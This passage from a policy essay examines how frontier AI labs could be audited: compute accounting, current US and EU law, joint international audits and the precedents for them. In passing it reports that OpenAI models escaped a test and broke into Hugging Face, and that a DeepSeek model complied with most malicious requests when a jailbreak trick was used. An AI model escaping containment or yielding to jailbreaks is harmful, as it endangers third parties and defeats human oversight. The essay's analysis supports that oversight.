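The terms improved over the autumn, because a company's right to redact openly is less dangerous than a right to edit or block. But METR got its best access on the project where it could publish the smallest share of its evidence. A company may reasonably show auditors more if it can keep some of it private. The auditor then needs the right to say that material was redacted, because readers would otherwise mistake a partial account for a complete one.

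### Auditing how a lab uses its compute

The check that Anthropic dropped is close to what Dean and Larsen proposed in November. Under their scheme, a company logs its compute, classifies it, discloses the totals and has a third party verify them.

Each entry in the log would record the chip-hours a job used and the type of work. Depending on the work, it would also show who ran the job, on which chips, with what data or model, and which other jobs it started. One invented research entry shows 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The log has to cover all the company's compute, including idle chips, or the percentages will mean little.

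The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit. Suppose a lab spends 96,000 hours of GB200 time on capabilities and 20,000 hours of older H100 time on safety. Safety gets 17% of the raw hours. If a GB200 does 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100, the capability work equals 240,000 H100 hours, and safety's share is 8%. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion rates.

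AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company might publish the results every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used.

Even a small sample can reveal misclassified projects. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% belonged there, the chance would be about 45%, but taking a fresh sample every two weeks would raise it to 97% within three months. This assumes that auditors recognise the errors, which is difficult for work that serves both purposes.

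A company can still misstate accounts like these, by mistake or on purpose. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown and propose further safeguards. They also want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial accounts or under regulation with stronger penalties. Executives who might face legal consequences would have a good reason to check the numbers themselves before publication.

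Auditors would need strict privacy rules, because the logs would include transcripts of what customers asked the models, unless those customers had opted out of data retention. Even a correct figure for safety compute wouldn't measure the quality of the research, so an auditor would still need to examine the projects, preferably with help from outside safety researchers.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

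Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

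California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

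The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find anyone qualified.

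Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $135 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so a company doesn't always choose its own evaluators.

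## The case for auditing AI internationally

People in most countries use the same few AI models, so a danger that one country's auditors miss can hurt people elsewhere. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, which developers worldwide use. In November, at an AI safety summit held by Barbados and the United Nations, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But compensation would come only after the damage, and a country of about 280,000 people can't audit every frontier model in advance.

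The case for joint audits concerns harms that can cross borders, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape human control. National regulators can deal alone with harms that stay local, such as wrong advice about a country's tax rules.

### Why separate national audits fall short

A country benefits from other countries' audits without paying for them. Suppose an audit costs $265,000, the estimate used earlier for METR's assessment of Anthropic, and is worth $100,000 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $1 million, but no single country would pay for it. If one of them gained $300,000, it would pay and the other nine would benefit for free. Britain is roughly in the position of the country that pays, because its AI Security Institute publishes results that any government can read.

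Free-riding leads to too few audits, and poor coordination leads countries to duplicate each other's. Both can happen at once. For example, several rich countries might test the newest American model for hacking ability while nobody tests a cheap model that millions of people use in Swahili.

Most governments also lack the staff and access to do this work. Few have anything like the AI Security Institute's 100 technical staff or its early access to models. Capacity varies even among countries with safety institutes. Nine members of the institutes' international network took part in a test of AI agents in July 2025, but only three ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion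 on AI.

Joint audits could also help rivals restrain themselves. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Suppose a lab values a joint slowdown at 10 points and a race at zero, and would lose 20 points by slowing down alone. If *p* is the chance that its rival also slows down, the lab gains on average from slowing down when 10p − 20(1 − p) is above zero, or when *p* is more than two-thirds. An audit that raised the lab's confidence in its rival's slowdown from 50% to 80% would therefore lead it to slow down too.

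An audit can slow a lab down only if the lab prefers a joint slowdown to a race. If the lab would rather keep racing even after its rival stopped, slowing it down would take penalties. President Trump's refusal to slow AI down suggests that the US government may have this preference.

### Fifty audits or five

Suppose ten countries want to audit the same five models. If each country works alone, they need 50 audits. If one team audits each model and all ten countries accept the results, they need five. In the table, each audit is assumed to take about half a year of one person's work, like METR's.

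| Arrangement | Audits, or equivalent work | Years of staff time | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country audits every model | 50 | 26 | 13.3 |
| One audit per model, which every country accepts | 5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| One audit per model, which five other countries repeat | 30 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Two audits per model, which the other eight countries check | 14 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The last row is based on the assumption that checking an audit takes a tenth as much work as doing one. Sharing audits could save at most $12 million, or $1.2 million per country, which is small compared with the AI Security Institute's budget. The saving in staff time, nearly 24 years of skilled work, matters more because the field is short of experienced people. Companies would also deal with fewer teams of auditors.

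Five audits are probably too few, because some repetition catches mistakes. If one team misses a serious fault 20% of the time and a second team's mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. American regulators missed the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software when they certified the plane, and many other countries' regulators relied too much on that certification. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews. Two audits per model would still save 72% of the work.

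The savings depend on mutual recognition, meaning that countries accept one another's audits instead of repeating them. To accept a foreign audit, a country needs to know that the auditors tested the model its own citizens will use. A company can change a model's filters or instructions without renaming the model, so an audit report would need a digital fingerprint of the model, a record of its safeguards, an expiry date, and a rule for retesting after updates.

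The country also has to trust the auditors. American officials might go easy on American labs, especially since part of the job of NIST's AI centre is to promote American AI. A team from another country would be more convincing. Building that trust can take a long time. The EU and the US agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the agreement wasn't fully working until 2019, after each side had assessed the other's inspectors. Countries would also want to see enough evidence to check an audit's conclusions, and to keep the right to repeat any test they doubted.

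Some testing would still have to happen locally. According to allAfrica, a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may therefore fail in Telugu. Mutual recognition suits tests of dangerous abilities better than tests of safeguards, because a model that can break into a network in English is dangerous everywhere.

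### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The closest thing to joint auditing today is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, but not China or India.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. For a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public tests, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. They used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. An early lesson was that small differences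 in method could change the scores, even on such simple tests.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, in which members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested how well models' safeguards held up in different languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), presented in Paris that February, reports that safeguards varied by language and that AI graders didn't always agree with human reviewers about whether an answer was safe. Two institutes could therefore give the same model different safety scores if they used different graders.

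In the third exercise, in July 2025, the members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), separately analyzes changes in the wording of instructions and bugs in the virtual machines. Both can make two teams' scores differ for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

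All three exercises aimed to improve methods, and none tested whether one country could rely on another's verdict. The US didn't take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which recorded each institute's role, found no later joint test. Agents have become far more capable in the 16 months since the third exercise, so the published exercises are a poor guide to how well the institutes would agree about today's models.

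In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers by the same criteria but sometimes vary the instructions they give models, because wording that suits one model may hide what another can do. This is sensible advice for comparing results, but the guidance covers only computer-graded tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. These are the parts of an audit on which countries most need to agree. The AI Security Institute says the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

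### Shared evidence and promises

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research and gives governments a common account of the risks, but its writers don't audit models. Governments can also ignore the report. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the organisers of the February 2025 summit moved discussion of the newly released report to a back room.

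Pressure for something stronger grew in 2026, partly from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter calling for international work on tools for pacing AI. Any such tool would require audits to check whether other labs were complying. The signatories' support is significant because they know how competitive the industry is, though a lab gives up much less when its employees sign a letter than when it opens its records.

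Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission made a more specific request on 21 September in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa supported the call, but the US, China, Britain and France weren't among the original signatories.

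President Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, Google and Meta were not on the first list, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

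In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and set up a shared public collection of testing tools and findings. If they do this, they will have much of what mutual recognition needs. But the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk. The published texts differ slightly, with the Dutch copy listing verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian copy omitting it.

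At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wants the framework to cover common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't do this work themselves. The next day, he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The comparison is good, but accountability in those industries took decades to build. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to finish the work.

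### Three possible designs

Governments could build on the existing network, create an inspectorate by treaty, or agree to accept audits by private firms that meet a common standard.

| | Network of national institutes | Treaty inspectorate | Accredited private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government pays for its own staff | Member states, largely according to income | Usually the companies |
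| Access to models | Voluntary, unless national law requires it | Whatever the treaty allows | By contract, or as a legal condition of sale |
| Precedent | Shared inspections of medicine factories | International Atomic Energy Agency | Shared audits of medical-device makers |
| Main weakness | Members can stop taking part | The most important countries may refuse to join | Auditors depend on their clients |

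The network is the easiest to expand because it already has staff, tools and working relationships. Members could start by dividing up the models, with two institutes testing each one and the others checking the results. No treaty would be necessary, but nobody could force a member to do its share. The United States, for example, was absent from the third joint test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspectorate. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they visit more than 1,300 facilities and other sites. The IAEA's regular budget in the mid-2020s was a little over €400 million a year, and verification took more than a third of it, or roughly $175 million. Members pay according to a scale based on the UN's, which depends mainly on national income, with a discount for poorer countries on the verification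 part. The US pays about a quarter, and China is the next largest contributor. Some countries also contribute voluntarily. The agency has at times run short of cash because large contributors paid late.

An AI inspectorate could be much smaller than the nuclear one, because there are far fewer frontier labs than nuclear sites. A team of six at each of 20 companies would cost about $60 million a year at $500,000 per person. If members split the cost on the IAEA's scale, the American share would be about $15 million, which is more than NIST's AI centre received for 2026. The cost would rise if inspectors also had to monitor data centres.

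The precedent has a serious flaw. The five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the US and China, accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. If an AI treaty gave its leading powers the same privilege, inspectors would have the least authority in the countries with the most dangerous models.

The best precedent for private auditors is the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US jointly approve auditing organisations, and a manufacturer pays one of them for a single audit that all five regulators can use. A similar scheme for AI could grow quickly, since auditors could hire at market salaries and work wherever the labs are. Governments would need to make the audits compulsory, because labs could otherwise skip them. Macron has argued that companies should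 have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a country, which would give auditors that kind of government backing.

### Trade secrets and national security

Companies worry that international audits would spread their secrets. An auditor who understands how a lab trains its models knows things that competitors would pay a lot for, and each additional government with access could leak them. Shared audits could reduce this risk, because ten separate national audits would expose a lab's secrets to ten teams, while two shared ones would expose them to two. The model can also stay on the lab's own computers, and other countries can receive the conclusions without the most sensitive evidence.

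This objection applies most strongly to a treaty inspectorate, because its staff would come from many countries, including rivals. The IAEA lets a country reject individual inspectors, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. But if labs' home countries rejected everyone with the right expertise, the inspections would be worth little.

International audits are harder when they involve national security. Auditors may need classified knowledge to find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, and their results could serve as instructions for an attacker. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks. A national institute can therefore run the secret tests itself and tell its partners only whether the model passed.

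Allied intelligence agencies already share conclusions in this way, so the network could probably do the same, though countries outside the alliance would have less reason to believe the answer. This objection applies most strongly to private auditors. A security clearance from one government usually doesn't give access to another's secrets, so a firm that worked in ten countries might be unable to run the most important tests in any of them.

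### Rivalry between the US and China

The US and China have the leading AI labs, and neither wants to give the other an advantage. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how far apart the two countries were in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that a close race would pressure labs in both countries to skip safety measures and would make governments reluctant to impose them. Anthropic thinks talks with China will go best if the US has a large lead. The company would profit from that lead, and China could just as easily conclude that it should catch up before agreeing to anything.

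Verification is also difficult. Inspectors can easily see a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers. Anthropic says training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

Rivals have nevertheless agreed to inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of missile factories. The two governments did this to check each other, without a neutral agency. Such direct inspections may suit the US and China better than a world inspectorate. However, the treaty took years to negotiate, and its verification methods took decades to develop.

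Other countries can also audit some Chinese models without China's permission, because anyone can download models that developers release openly. The American centre has tested one from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. It complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But outsiders may soon know less about Chinese models, because Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best ones private and only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025.

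Rivalry therefore does the most damage to a treaty inspectorate, which couldn't verify a slowdown between the two countries unless both joined. A network can still do useful work without China, such as auditing Chinese models sold in members' markets.

### Weak standards and slow agreements

If countries don't agree on what makes a good audit, accepting one another's results could spread bad ones. This is a real problem, since the network's guidance leaves out agents and alignment. Common standards can also do harm if they entrench a poor method, because every auditor would then miss the same fault.

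Countries can start auditing AI together before they agree on everything. They could begin with a few narrow questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular simulated network, and have two institutes test the same model by different methods. Where the results differed, the institutes would learn something about the methods as well as the model. The American, British and Singaporean teams worked this way in the 2024 pilot.

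Weak standards would do the most damage among private auditors, because a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick the most lenient one. Two public institutes with different methods may waste effort. Governments should therefore be slow to accept private audits of alignment, which has no settled test. They could accept private audits of specific capabilities sooner.

A treaty inspectorate would use a single set of methods, but it would probably be set up too late to audit the next few generations of models. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and states did not agree on a template for stronger inspection powers until 1997. By contrast, METR's assessments of AI agents can go out of date within months.

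Governments can do useful work before a treaty is complete. More than 180 countries have signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has never taken effect because several required countries haven't ratified it. The organisation preparing for it has still built hundreds of monitoring stations worldwide, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI inspectorate could start the same way, with the institutes' network doing joint audits while diplomats negotiate. The network moves faster than a treaty body, but its members took 20 months to produce their first guidance.

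### Capture by the companies

Companies could gain too much influence over an international auditor. Private auditors are the most exposed, because their income comes from the firms they examine. National institutes are less exposed, but most can test unreleased models only if companies agree. A treaty inspectorate with a legal right of entry would be the best protected, although companies could still lobby governments while they negotiate the treaty.

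Auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists including Esther Duflo ran an experiment on audits of factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

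Governments could set up AI audits along the same lines, with labs paying into a fund and a public body assigning auditors at random. Rechecking the results would be harder, because measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its users. There are also so few qualified auditors that random assignment would make little difference at first, and many of them know people at the labs.

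A common fund wouldn't solve the problem of getting access to models. The EU has gone furthest toward solving it, since the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it. If the Commission invited experts from other institutes in the network to join those evaluations, countries with no such power could learn about models that companies might otherwise refuse to show them.
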